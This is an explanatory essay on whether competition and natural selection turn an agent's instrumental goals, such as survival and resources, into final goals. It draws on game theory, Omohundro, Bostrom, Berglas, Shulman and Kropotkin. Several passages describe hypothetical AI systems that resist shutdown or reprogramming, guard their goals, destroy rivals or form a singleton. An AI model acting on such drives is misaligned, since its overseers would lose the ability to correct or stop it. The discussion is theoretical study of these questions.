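# Natural selection among agents with different values, and what it implies for the goals of AI systems

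## Goals, natural selection and the games used to study cooperation

Natural selection is change in a population whose members vary, pass on their traits and multiply at different rates because of those traits. Biologists developed the idea for plants and animals, but it can also apply to agents, meaning anything that chooses its actions to pursue a goal, such as a person, a company or an artificial intelligence (AI) system. When agents with different values compete, copy themselves and die out, some values may spread at the expense of others. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about which values would spread.

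One claim in the debate is that selection favours agents who value survival, resources and capability for their own sake. Another is that selection favours cooperators, meaning agents who accept a loss so that another agent gains more than they lose. Writers from the Russian naturalist Peter Kropotkin to the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak have defended versions of the second claim. Both claims can be true, because what an agent wants is separate from how it treats the agents it meets, but readers often take the second as a rebuttal of the first.

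Both claims could hold in a population of agents that value their own survival above everything and help each other because the help is returned. If hoarders who never help anyone took over, that would support the claim about survival and refute the one about cooperation. Agents with an arbitrary aim, such as collecting stamps, might instead benefit so much from trading favours that they displace everyone else, which would support the claim about cooperation and refute the one about survival. If chance alone decided which agents multiplied, neither claim would hold. Cooperation in this sense also doesn't imply goodwill towards third parties, since the members of a cartel cooperate with one another at their customers' expense.

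### Final and instrumental goals

An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal because it helps with something else the agent values. The same aim can be final for one agent and instrumental for another, and an observer may be unable to tell which for a long time. For example, a miser and a couple saving for a house both put money aside every month, and the difference shows only when the house comes up for sale and the couple spends their savings while the miser keeps his.

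Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would come to protect themselves, guard their goals and gather resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on the same argument, used a chess-playing robot to illustrate how these drives could arise without any fear of death or love of wealth. The robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so its goal of playing chess gives it a reason to stay on. It would play less chess if someone reprogrammed it to play draughts, so it has a reason to resist the change. More energy, matter and computing time would help it play more or better chess, so it has a reason to acquire them.

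In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain intermediate aims raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discussed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Roko Mijic had called aims of this kind "universal instrumental values" in 2008. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and nobody would say that people who file their tax returns have a drive to do so, though most people file them.

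Bostrom's version has exceptions. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain, since intelligence takes energy to maintain and the animal has little further use for it. A program that can copy itself exactly may have little reason to preserve any one copy, so long as something with the same goals carries on. An agent may even have reason to change its final goals. If others can inspect its motives, it might make keeping promises a final goal, because partners would then trust it with better deals. Bostrom also warned that other powerful agents complicate the picture in ways nobody yet fully understands, which is important here because selection requires a population.

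The basic argument does not involve selection. It applies to a single agent without rivals, and it concerns means. Omohundro did discuss competition in one example, where someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person travels in circles and pays for every leg, and a competitor who notices the inconsistency can profit from it. Omohundro concluded that markets and biological evolution both push agents towards consistent, rational behaviour, at least where competitors are already exploiting a weakness. Bostrom thought the pressure was weaker, because an agent loses little by being somewhat incoherent if it never bets or does not expect to meet bookmakers who would exploit it. Even on Omohundro's view, the pressure makes agents better at pursuing their goals but does not affect which goals they have, since a consistent stamp collector is as hard to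 exploit as a consistent miser. The claim about selection requires a further step, from agents that want survival as a means to agents that want it as an end.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom paired instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to reach ends. A brilliant planner could care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allowed some minor limits. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis can hold even if there are moral truths, because an agent could be superb at planning and still lack the ability to grasp those truths or be moved by them.

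Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form says that some possible design gives an agent with a given goal. The strong form says that building such an agent is no harder than the goal itself makes it. The entry supports this with a thought experiment in which aliens offer people a fortune for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, so an agent that simply wanted paperclips should be able to reason about them just as well.

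The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible and leaves open which are likely to arise. It contradicts the view that any AI system, however people build it, must end up valuing only its own survival, but it is compatible with the view that a particular process tends to produce such systems. Bostrom himself expected an evolved alien to have motives related to food, injury, predators and offspring, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of them. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, grants that strange goals are logically possible but argues that among agents that must persist and compete in rich environments, natural selection favors goals that involve intelligence and keeping options open.

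Arbital's entry offers a reply of sorts. An intelligent paperclip-maker does science because it sees that science will lead to more paperclips, and it is at no disadvantage against an agent that loves science for its own sake. If that is right, the two agents behave alike and multiply at the same rate, so selection favors neither. Anyone who thinks selection leads agents to value survival or resources as ends has to find some disadvantage in valuing them only as means.

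### What natural selection requires

The evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
2. Differential multiplication: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates. The rate at which a type multiplies relative to others is its fitness.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

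While all three conditions hold, the population evolves. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007) pointed out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that the third condition, as worded here, is too strict, because the trait has to be heritable but fitness does not. Suppose that tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and that height runs in families. The next generation will be taller on average even if height brings no advantage from then on. Later formulations, including Lewontin's own, require only that offspring resemble their parents.

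Lewontin's conditions for natural selection don't mention genes. He noted that offspring could just as well resemble their parents because of culture, and that anything with variation, reproduction and heredity may evolve. His simplest case was a test tube in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let an enzyme copy strands of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information in some viruses. Copying errors produced new variants. When the experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying, the original strand took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Over about eight minutes, the original multiplied fourfold and the mutant about seventeenfold. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage, so its fitness depended on its surroundings as well as on the strand itself.

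Natural selection can occur without a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Godfrey-Smith gave a simpler example in which every individual splits into exactly two, but one type does so daily and the other every second day. After ten days, a single founder of the faster type has 1,024 descendants and a founder of the slower type has 32. It is less clear whether deaths alone count as natural selection. If disease removes the weaker members of a population and nobody reproduces, the mix changes, but Godfrey-Smith was inclined to call this only part of natural selection.

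He also saw no deep theoretical difference between natural and artificial selection, because preference and choice help decide who reproduces in many wild species too. A computer program can therefore satisfy Lewontin's conditions even when people do the copying, if its versions differ, copies keep those differences, and the differences affect how often people copy each version.

Selection can also act on several levels at once, and in opposite directions. Lewontin described a mutant particle in the mould *Aspergillus* that multiplies faster inside a cell than the normal particle does, but moulds that carry only the mutant die. Researchers who study cooperation try to model conflicts like this one with games.

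### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the donation game

In mathematics, a game consists of a list of players, the choices open to each, and the payoffs that follow from every combination of choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player receives T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector, where T > R > P > S. For repeated play, theorists usually add that R exceeds the average of T and S, so that the players cannot do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

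The donation game is a special case defined by two numbers. Each player may pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, where b is larger than c. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player's own payoffs are as follows.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

Defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other player does, because it saves the cost of cooperating. If both players defect, each gets nothing, although each could have had 2 if both had cooperated. In *Mathematical Models of Cooperation*, the mathematician Hauert compares this dilemma to the defensive ring that musk oxen form around their young when wolves attack. Each ox would be safer in the second row, but if every ox stepped back, the ring would collapse.

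### The replicator equation

Theorists turn a game into a model of evolution by treating payoffs as fitness. They usually add each payoff to a baseline rate of reproduction, so a payoff of −1 means fewer offspring than the baseline rather than a negative number. They also assume a very large, well-mixed population, in which any two individuals are equally likely to meet.

Let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator always pays 1 and receives 3 whenever the partner cooperates, which happens with probability x, so cooperators earn 3x − 1 on average. Defectors receive the same benefits and pay nothing, so they earn 3x. The average over the whole population is x(3x − 1) + (1 − x)(3x), which comes to 2x. Under the replicator equation, a type's share grows in proportion to its fitness minus the population's average fitness:

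dx/dt = x × (cooperators' payoff − average payoff) = x × (3x − 1 − 2x) = −x(1 − x)

The result is negative for every mixture of the two types.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn | Average | Rate of change of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.09 |

Starting from 99% of the population, cooperators fall to 1% in a little over nine units of time, and selection steadily lowers the average payoff from 1.98 to 0.02. In a large population, defectors would still earn only 1 more than cooperators even with b = 300, because both types collect the benefit equally often. In a small population, a larger benefit increases the defectors' advantage. *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* gives this advantage among N players as c + b/(N −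 1), which is about 1.33 for ten players with b = 3 and c = 1. The second term is there because nobody plays against themselves, so a defector has one more cooperator to meet than a cooperator has.

The equation also covers populations in which nobody is born or dies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes a rule of imitation in which each player looks at one other player chosen at random and, if that player earned more, switches to the same strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings. The economist Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that this rule leads to the same equation. The model cannot introduce a type that is absent, so a population made up entirely of cooperators would stay that way until a defector arrived from outside the model.

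Cooperation always declines in this setting, so models in which it survives have to change the setting, for example by letting players meet repeatedly or meet their own type more often than chance would produce. Hauert questions whether the Prisoner's Dilemma is the right game, because biologists have seldom shown that real animals are playing it. He suggests the snowdrift game as an alternative. Two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift, and both get home if either one shovels. With the same numbers, a driver who shovels alone gets 3 − 1 = 2, two who share the work get 2.5 each, one who stays idle while the other shovels gets 3, and two idle drivers get nothing. Shovelling is now the better choice when the other driver stays idle. Under the replicator equation, the population settles at 80% cooperators with an average payoff of 2.4, compared with 2.5 if everyone shovelled.

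### Evolutionary stability

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can invade once the strategy is common. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price popularized the concept in 1973. Maynard Smith credited Price with the idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*. Formally, one of two conditions must hold for every possible newcomer. Either the common strategy earns more against itself than the newcomer earns against it, or those two payoffs are equal and the common strategy earns more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against itself.

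In the donation game, defection passes the first test because a defector among defectors earns 0, while a lone cooperator among them earns −1. Cooperation fails both tests because a lone defector among cooperators earns 3, while the cooperators earn 2. The second test matters when a newcomer at first does no worse than the residents. Suppose that two players of a new type earn 2 each when they meet, and that players in every other pairing earn 1 each. The first newcomer earns the same as the residents, so selection doesn't act against it. Once there are several newcomers, they begin to meet each other and earn more than the residents.

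Theorists ask the same question about preferences as about strategies: if most agents act on one final goal, could a few agents with a different goal out-multiply them? The answer depends on the game and on who meets whom, and there may be no stable winner. In rock-paper-scissors, every pure strategy loses to another. Choosing among the three at random isn't evolutionarily stable either, because newcomers who always play rock do as well on average as the random players, whether they meet random players or each other.

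## The argument that selection turns means into ends

### Universal instrumental values as a moral proposal

In 2008 Roko Mijic, then a mathematics student, proposed that people should treat universal instrumental values, such as survival, resources and knowledge, as ends in themselves. He preferred them to the goods philosophers usually list, such as happiness, health and truth. He liked their objectivity, since whether most agents would find something useful doesn't depend on who asks.

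Richard Hollerith, who had been working on a similar idea for longer, called his version "goal system zero". An agent following it would try to make the process that carries out its goals more secure and robust, which would probably involve sending machines away from Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. The agent would also try to improve its model of reality, chiefly through physics and cosmology. The system specifies no further purpose for the security or the knowledge.

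The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that Mijic had lost sight of what means are for. A car is useful for buying chocolate and getting to dinner parties, and nearly every agent benefits from being able to travel, but it would be odd to conclude that one should drive around with no destination. Mijic's list included creativity but not driving, and Yudkowsky suspected that he had picked the items he already found appealing. There is also no action that every possible mind would take, because for any action one can describe a mind whose only goal is to avoid it. Yudkowsky granted that the number of agents who pursue an aim can be an objective fact, like the amount of health in a region, but an agent need not care about either. Mijic later accepted most of this criticism. He had also said that he would not build such a new idea into the goals of an AI system, because that would be far too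 dangerous.

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, raised a problem more directly related to competition. Suppose one agent wants as much pleasure in the world as possible and another wants as much suffering. Both need energy, but neither wants agents in general to have it. If a button gave free energy to the first agent, the second would refuse to press it and might give up resources to destroy it. Mijic answered that he had been considering each agent in isolation. Once the two share a world with limited resources, they have reason to fight over the means they both need. Turning those means into final goals wouldn't help, because if both agents valued survival for its own sake, each would value its own survival rather than the other's.

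### From moral proposal to evolutionary prediction

An evolutionary argument, unlike a moral one, doesn't depend on convincing anyone, because agents with the values that selection favors multiply and the others dwindle.

The biologist Richard Dawkins argued in *God's Utility Function* that life has no higher purpose than the survival of DNA. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are. The title refers to a thought experiment about what an engineer would have been trying to maximize if they had designed living things. In an essay with the same title, the writer Tim Tyler answered that it was entropy production, here meaning the rate at which usable energy turns into waste heat. Trees grow tall to reach sunlight before their neighbours do, and a rainforest is very good at turning sunlight into heat. Tyler argued that selection has favoured whatever reached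 the available energy and used it up first.

Even if Tyler is right about living systems as a whole, that tells us little about what any agent wants. A stamp factory with its own power station turns usable energy into heat, and so does a hospital, though they serve different purposes. Tyler also notes that organisms don't always use energy as fast as they can, because they store fat and use their brains to anticipate shortages.

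Human psychology provides a better example of means that became ends. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* describes human emotions as evolution's instrumental policies, which people now pursue for their own sake. For example, people enjoy sex even when they use birth control. But evolution mostly gave people narrow ends, such as sex, sweet food and novelty, rather than survival or resources in general. These ends don't track reproduction closely either. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) points out that people who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm or egg banks at every opportunity, and most people don't. He thought that if technology and society stood still, people might evolve either a direct desire for offspring or a strong aversion to birth control. Both would raise the birth rate, so selection for more children wouldn't determine which final goal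 people ended up with.

The philosopher Nick Land makes the stronger claim that selection turns agency into self-preservation, the acquisition of resources and the improvement of one's own intelligence. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* builds on his work and argues that nature "has not produced final values except by exaggerating instrumental ones". Intelligence comes first among these instrumental values because it improves all the other means and, unlike a claw, helps an animal in many ways of life.

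Land also appeals to the fossil record, in which large, independent brains appear only in the last few million years. He takes this as a sign that it is hard for evolution to keep a clever mind tied to fixed purposes. A simpler explanation is that brains use a lot of energy and may not benefit most animals enough to justify it. A commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* made a related point about ants, which are very successful without being clever. If small programs can copy themselves using few resources and take useful parts from one another, large numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might outcompete a few very intelligent ones. The essay's author answered that ants aren't competing with people to control the universe, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. That answer restricts the claim to contests in which intelligence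 decides the outcome.

### The argument from the cost of a goal

Anthony Berglas gave the plainest version of the argument in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*. He imagined several superintelligent systems that all make paperclips. A random event or a programming error removes one system's goal of making paperclips and leaves it with only a tendency to keep existing. Because it no longer spends resources on paperclips, it gradually becomes better at existing than the others and displaces them. Berglas compared giving an AI system a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. A skilled person may keep the pencil upright for a long time, but eventually a puff of wind knocks it over, and it does not return to its point by itself.

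The argument has five steps:

1. Agents have different final goals, and their copies inherit those goals.
2. Serving a goal uses resources that an agent could have put into growth.
3. Agents without that expense grow faster.
4. Competition lasts long enough for the difference in growth to matter.
5. The agents that remain value survival, resources and capability for their own sake.

A program can copy itself exactly, which makes inheritance easy but removes the errors that supply new variants. Several readers of Berglas's essay replied that a paperclip maker, like Omohundro's chess robot, would guard against changes to its goals and try to destroy rivals with other goals while they were still weak. Others pointed out that selection takes many rounds of copying. A system that a laboratory has just built may not have been through any, and its designers could give it the goal of finishing one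 task and shutting down.

Whether pursuing a goal helps or hinders survival depends on the surroundings, as Berglas's own examples show. An apple tree uses energy to grow fruit, but people look after the tree because of the fruit. While people control a paperclip-making system, they keep it running because it makes paperclips, so a copy that stopped making them would disappear. Berglas accepts this and expects the selection pressure to reverse only after people lose control.

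Some behaviour that uses a lot of resources also benefits an agent as a signal. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is strong enough to grow and carry one. Bostrom considered whether dancing, poetry and play might survive in a technologically advanced society for the same reason, and he was sceptical. Many of these displays help animals attract mates, which software doesn't need to do. An auditor could inspect a program directly, much as a bank relies more on a customer's financial records than on an expensive watch. And some signals only waste resources, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest destroyed much of their own property to outdo each other.

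According to the 2026 essay, an agent that values paperclips is at a disadvantage in thinking as well as in production. To keep making paperclips, a very intelligent agent must preserve a clear concept of a paperclip while its understanding of physics changes. It must still treat paperclips as a final goal after working out that an accident of training gave it that goal, and it must reject changes to its motives that would make it more competitive. All of this takes computing power, and the essay argues that in a ruthless race the agent may lose to rivals that pursue power more directly.

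This disadvantage is real, but its size is unknown, and agents that value survival have a version of it too. When such an agent rewrites itself, it has to decide whether the new version counts as the same agent. Berglas himself notes that an AI system that replaces its own program could, from the old version's point of view, be committing suicide. "Intelligence" and "capability" also need definitions, and those may change as much as the definition of a paperclip does.

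The last step depends on what Berglas means by a goal. He says that existing is the only ultimate goal of any agent, and he applies this to toasters, since a toaster that doesn't make toast ends up on a rubbish tip. But a toaster doesn't want anything. People keep it because it is useful, just as they kept running the chess program Deep Blue because it won games. Neither fact means that the machine pursues survival. An agent could last for a billion years because it was good at surviving and still value survival only as a way to collect stamps.

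Human history gives mixed evidence on this step. The 2026 essay cites particle colliders and rockets as signs that narrow evolved drives broaden as intelligence grows, so that a desire to explore the next valley becomes a desire to map the early universe. It also mentions people who ruin their lives over chess, but they fit the theory badly. Intelligence seems to have given people a greater variety of final goals, many of which do nothing for their power or survival.

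### The advantage of patience

Arbital's point about the paperclip-maker that does science also applies to growth. While it is competing, an agent that can plan ahead may have good reason to behave like one that cares only about growing.

Suppose that two lineages start with one unit of capital each and that capital grows by 5% a period. A lineage of expanders reinvests everything. A lineage of stamp collectors spends 1% of its capital on stamps at the end of every period and reinvests the rest. After n periods, the collectors have 0.99ⁿ times as much capital as the expanders. The table also includes a lineage of patient collectors, who want stamps just as much but plan to buy them all after period 500.

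| Periods | Impatient collectors' share against expanders | Patient collectors' share against expanders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 26.8% | 50% |
| 200 | 11.8% | 50% |
| 300 | 4.7% | 50% |
| 500 | 0.65% | 50% |

The impatient collectors lose almost their entire share, as the argument from cost predicts, but the patient collectors, who have exactly the same final goal, lose nothing. Selection in this example therefore acts on impatience and not on the content of the goal.

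Waiting also gets collectors more stamps. For each unit of starting capital, the patient collectors have about 39 billion units to spend by period 500. The impatient collectors have spent about 69 million and have 258 million left, so they can spend at most 327 million in total. If the price of stamps stays the same, the patient collectors end up with about 120 times as many. An agent that cares how many stamps it gets, but not when, therefore has a reason to wait even if it has no rivals.

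An agent can somewhat prefer to have stamps sooner and still wait. If a stamp next period is worth 97% as much to it as a stamp now, saving is better, because a unit of capital grows to 1.05 and 1.05 × 0.97 is about 1.02. If it is worth only 95% as much, the agent buys now, because 1.05 × 0.95 is just under 1. Agents that love power can also be impatient. A commenter on Berglas's essay imagined one that is indifferent between a 25% chance of ultimate power today and a 50% chance tomorrow. Such an agent might take a reckless gamble and lose to a paperclip maker willing to wait.

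The example also shows that agents can lose a competition without dying out. After 500 periods the impatient collectors hold less than 1% of the total, but they are 258 million times richer than when they started. Bostrom distinguished agents that run out of resources and die out from agents that survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, as a shrinking fraction of the whole. He was writing about agents whose lives include some consciousness and enjoyment, while their rivals do nothing but work. Being a shrinking fraction might be quite acceptable to them if nobody can take what they have, but he doubted that they could hold off much larger competitors forever.

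### Competition between interstellar colonists

The most detailed discussion of patience concerns the settlement of space. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) models a wave of colonists spreading outwards after a million years of research, when technology has almost stopped improving and nearly everyone has access to it. The useful resources lie around "oases" such as stars, separated by nearly empty space. Since everyone has the same technology, even a small difference in how colonists use their resources could determine who reaches new oases first, so they might burn up whole star systems for a little extra speed.

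Shulman asked how badly colonists with other values would do in such a race. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations, one that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and one that wants only to expand as fast as possible. The first can send out probes that behave exactly like the expanders' probes until there is nowhere left to go, and only then start creating happy lives. Its probes have to carry instructions for that last step, but they already carry an AI system, star charts and a huge store of technical knowledge. Shulman estimated that the instructions might increase the data on board by one part in a billion and slow the probe by one part in a trillion. The first civilization's probes would then fall behind by a hundredth of a light year while the expanders travelled 10 billion light years, and variation in the distances between stars would have a far larger effect.

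The stamp collector example shows why the size of the loss matters so much. When a lineage loses a small fraction s of its capital each period, its capital relative to a rival's after n periods is roughly e^(−sn). A loss of 1% per period over 500 periods gives sn = 5, and the lineage nearly vanishes. A loss of one part in a trillion per period over the same time leaves a gap of less than one part in a billion. Over unlimited time, any such loss would be decisive. Shulman answers that colonists don't have unlimited time, because the expansion of the universe leaves only galaxies within a few billion light years potentially accessible.

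A limit of this kind also gives patient agents a reason to stop reinvesting. If reinvesting always brought further gains, a patient stamp collector might never buy a stamp, and it would make little practical difference whether it wanted stamps or growth. In Shulman's scenario, extra speed becomes less valuable as the accessible universe fills up. The colonists who want happy lives have no reason to burn the last oases they reach, and they could cut back on waste well before then.

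Hanson agreed that colonists who control much of the initial frontier could end up with much of whatever resources remain unburned, but said this would take great foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person with that much patience.

### When an agent cannot copy its rivals

The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a general version of this idea the strategy-stealing assumption. If one agent has an effective way of gaining influence, agents with other goals can copy it and keep roughly the share of influence they started with. Christiano has listed exceptions, and the arguments about patience suggest several.

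Some goals can't be postponed. A person who wants to save a sick friend gains nothing from a larger fortune in 500 years. Bostrom described a society of uploads, meaning software copies of human minds, in which it is cheaper to hire a specialist program for arithmetic, language or personal decisions than to do these things oneself. Some uploads would rather keep their own abilities, like people who enjoy knitting their own cardigans, and they lose ground to those who hire out everything. They can't put off using their abilities until later, because they value remaining the kind of mind that does these things itself. The content of a goal does matter here, because it determines whether an agent can delay pursuing it.

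Other goals rule out certain tactics. An agent that cares about bystanders can't copy a rival that gains an advantage by poisoning them, so selection favours the rival even when both are equally patient. Waiting is also risky if savings are hard to protect, since an agent that never spends makes an attractive target. Shulman thought the distances between stars would make defence easier, but that doesn't help agents that share a planet or a computer network.

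A patient agent also has to keep its goal while it waits. Suppose that in each period, copying errors turn 0.1% of the patient collectors into pure expanders, and none turn back. After 500 periods, 39% of the lineage no longer wants stamps, even though wanting them was no disadvantage. This resembles Berglas's falling pencil, but the loss comes from one-way copying errors, not selection. Errors in the opposite direction would slow the loss.

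Shulman expected such errors to be rare because computers can compare several copies of the same data and correct the differences. A commenter on Berglas's essay objected that these safeguards use resources too, which puts an AI system with fixed goals at a disadvantage. Berglas argued that a population of agents that value existence doesn't need them, because selection removes any member that becomes worse at existing. He is right about members that immediately start using resources for other things, but selection wouldn't remove an expander that had turned into a patient collector, because it would behave as before. The disadvantage of a patient lineage is therefore no larger than what it gives up to protect its goal. That might be tiny if the goal takes up little memory, and large if protecting it means forgoing useful improvements to the agent's own mind.

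### The disputed points in the 2026 essay

Selection between agents could also end before it has much effect, if a "singleton" formed, which is Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats this as the most serious objection to its argument, because an AI system with a foolish goal might need to win only once. It answers that a singleton would still have to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its own descendants, all of which require intelligence. In a later exchange the author added that Rome, the Mongol khanate and the British Empire each dominated their own world for a time, then stagnated or broke up, and competition resumed among the parts.

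These empires had to deal with rivals, ambitious officials and successors who wanted different things, but an AI system whose parts all share one goal might not face these problems. No one in the debate denies that the work of staying in control gives a singleton a reason to value intelligence as a means. Berglas argued that the parts of a single AI system would compete with each other, as when a better theorem-proving program replaces an older one. But a system whose goal is to make paperclips will keep whichever program helps it make more of them. This competition improves the tools without changing the final goal, unless the parts can gain resources in ways the system as a whole doesn't control.

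Some defenders of the orthogonality thesis replied that the 2026 essay attacks a position nobody holds. They thought it obvious that competition makes some goals likelier than others, and they already expected an agent's goals to shift as its understanding of the world changed. The essay does say what would count against its own view:

- More capable models keep their exact training targets through major changes in how they understand the world.
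- Systems that modify themselves protect the goals they inherited and don't drift towards keeping more options open.
- Agents that pursue intelligence regularly lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals in complex environments.
- Reflection tends not to weaken narrow goals, in people or in AI systems.
- A singleton fixes a simple goal in place before selection can act. The essay says this would make its view much less comforting, even if the view were correct in the long run.

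The contest between agents would test the claim about selection most directly, but its result would depend on how patient the narrow agents were. If they spent on their goals from the start, they could lose for the same reason as the impatient stamp collectors. A fair test would include narrow agents that can save, and would last long enough for them to start spending. Observations of drifting goals would be even harder to interpret. A model's goals might change because of further training, copying errors or its own reflection, and none of these requires agents with one goal to multiply faster than agents with another.

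## Field observation: Kropotkin and mutual aid among animals

In *Mutual Aid*, Kropotkin (1902) argued from observations of animals that those which help each other have the best chance of surviving. Animals have competed and reproduced for hundreds of millions of years, whereas the arguments about stamp collectors and paperclip makers concern imagined agents. Kropotkin, a Russian nobleman, geographer and anarchist living in exile in England, wrote the book as a reply to the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's chief defender.

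### Huxley's essay and Kropotkin's reply

Huxley (1888), in *The Struggle for Existence in Human Society*, compared the animal world to a gladiators' show, in which the strongest, the swiftest and the most cunning live to fight another day. He called nature "non-moral" rather than evil. The deer is well built for escaping and the wolf is equally well built for catching it, so anyone who credits nature with kindness to the deer must also blame it for helping the wolf. He also denied that the struggle reliably improves anything. If the Earth cooled far enough, he argued, only simple organisms that can live in ice and snow would survive.

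Huxley believed that early humans lived like other animals and fought continually with anyone outside their families. Society began when some of them agreed to keep the peace. But peace lets the population grow, which brings the struggle back. Britain had 36 million people in 1888, added more than 300,000 a year and could not feed half of them from its own soil, so it had to outsell its neighbours or starve. On this view, people must restrain their natural impulses in order to cooperate.

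Kropotkin agreed that life is a struggle and that the fittest survive, but he distinguished two kinds of struggle. In the direct kind, members of a species compete with each other for food and safety. In the kind Darwin called metaphorical, they contend, often together, with cold, drought and other adverse circumstances. Darwin's own examples were two hungry dogs competing for food and a plant struggling against drought at the edge of a desert. Kropotkin thought Darwin's followers had concentrated on direct competition. He concluded that mutual aid was as much a law of nature as mutual struggle, and probably more important for evolution.

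### What Kropotkin saw in Siberia

Kropotkin served in Siberia as a young army officer from 1862 to 1866, soon after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. He and a zoologist friend, Polyakov, looked for the fierce competition within species that Darwin had led them to expect, but seldom found it. Instead they found terrible weather, with early snow in October that could make an area the size of France and Germany impassable for grazing animals and kill thousands of them.

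The horses and cattle of Transbaikalia, east of Lake Baikal, gave Kropotkin his best evidence that something other than competition limited animal populations. They grazed outdoors all winter and were exhausted by spring, when several days of ice or a snowstorm could kill many of them. He estimated that the land held enough food for five or ten times as many animals, but the grass lay under the snow, and every horse had the same difficulty reaching it. When an owner put out even a little hay on the worst days, his herd grew.

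Kropotkin used a human example against the economist Thomas Malthus, who had argued that population tends to outgrow its food supply. In some villages of south-eastern Russia, 60 children were born each year for every thousand inhabitants, yet the population had not grown in eighty years. The villagers had plenty to eat but no sanitation. A third of the babies died before they were six months old, and only about 17 in 100 reached the age of twenty. Most died before they could compete with anyone, so the lack of growth was not evidence of the desperate competition for food that a follower of Malthus might infer.

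These cases are good evidence against the assumption that animals always fill the land to its limit. They are weaker evidence about selection, which doesn't need a shortage of food. A horse that is slightly better at digging through snow will leave more foals without taking any grass from its neighbours. Kropotkin accepted that hard winters select for endurance, but he thought they left the survivors too weak for any progress. But as Huxley had pointed out, selection need not produce progress. Plentiful food also doesn't protect helpful animals from cheats, since cheats still avoid the effort and risk of helping.

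### The animal cases

*Mutual Aid* describes how thousands of deer, from a territory almost as large as Great Britain, gathered to cross the Amur river where it was narrowest after early snow had fallen in the mountains. Cossacks killed thousands of them every day along some forty miles of the bank, but the deer kept coming. Kropotkin admired the sociability that he thought had brought so many scattered groups together. But each deer may simply have taken the easiest way out of the snow, just as people leaving a flooded valley by its only bridge form a crowd even if nobody helps anybody else.

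Kropotkin also described more obvious teamwork. Pelicans form a wide half-circle facing the shore and paddle inwards, trapping the fish against it. Each bird probably catches more this way than it would alone, which would explain why selection favours joining in. It is harder to explain why small birds gather to drive off a hawk or an eagle. One naturalist saw toucans and other birds surround a Brazilian eagle, which usually put up with them but now and then caught one. Driving off a predator is much closer to the donation game, because a bird that stayed on its branch would be just as safe afterwards without having taken the risk.

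Kropotkin took many of his cases from other people's reports, and later research has cast doubt on some of them. Burying beetles bury small dead animals as food for their larvae and lay their eggs beside the corpses. According to Kropotkin, a beetle that finds a dead mouse calls up to ten others to help, and they don't quarrel over who will lay eggs in it. In the 1930s the German zoologist Erna Pukowski watched these beetles more closely and found that they do fight others of their own sex until one pair holds the corpse, so some of Kropotkin's helpers were probably rivals.

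His comparisons between species are also open to doubt. He pointed out that sociable grazing animals vastly outnumber the carnivores. But carnivores would be scarcer even if they were just as sociable, because each one has to eat many other animals in its lifetime. He suggested that apes that live alone or in small groups were the remnants of species that had once been more numerous, and that the gorilla at least had once been sociable. He also believed that most solitary birds and mammals had lived in societies before people hunted them. That may be true of some, but if every exception can be explained this way, the rule is very hard to test. Kropotkin acknowledged that his book showed animals in too favourable a light, but he thought this was unavoidable after so much had been written about pitiless struggle.

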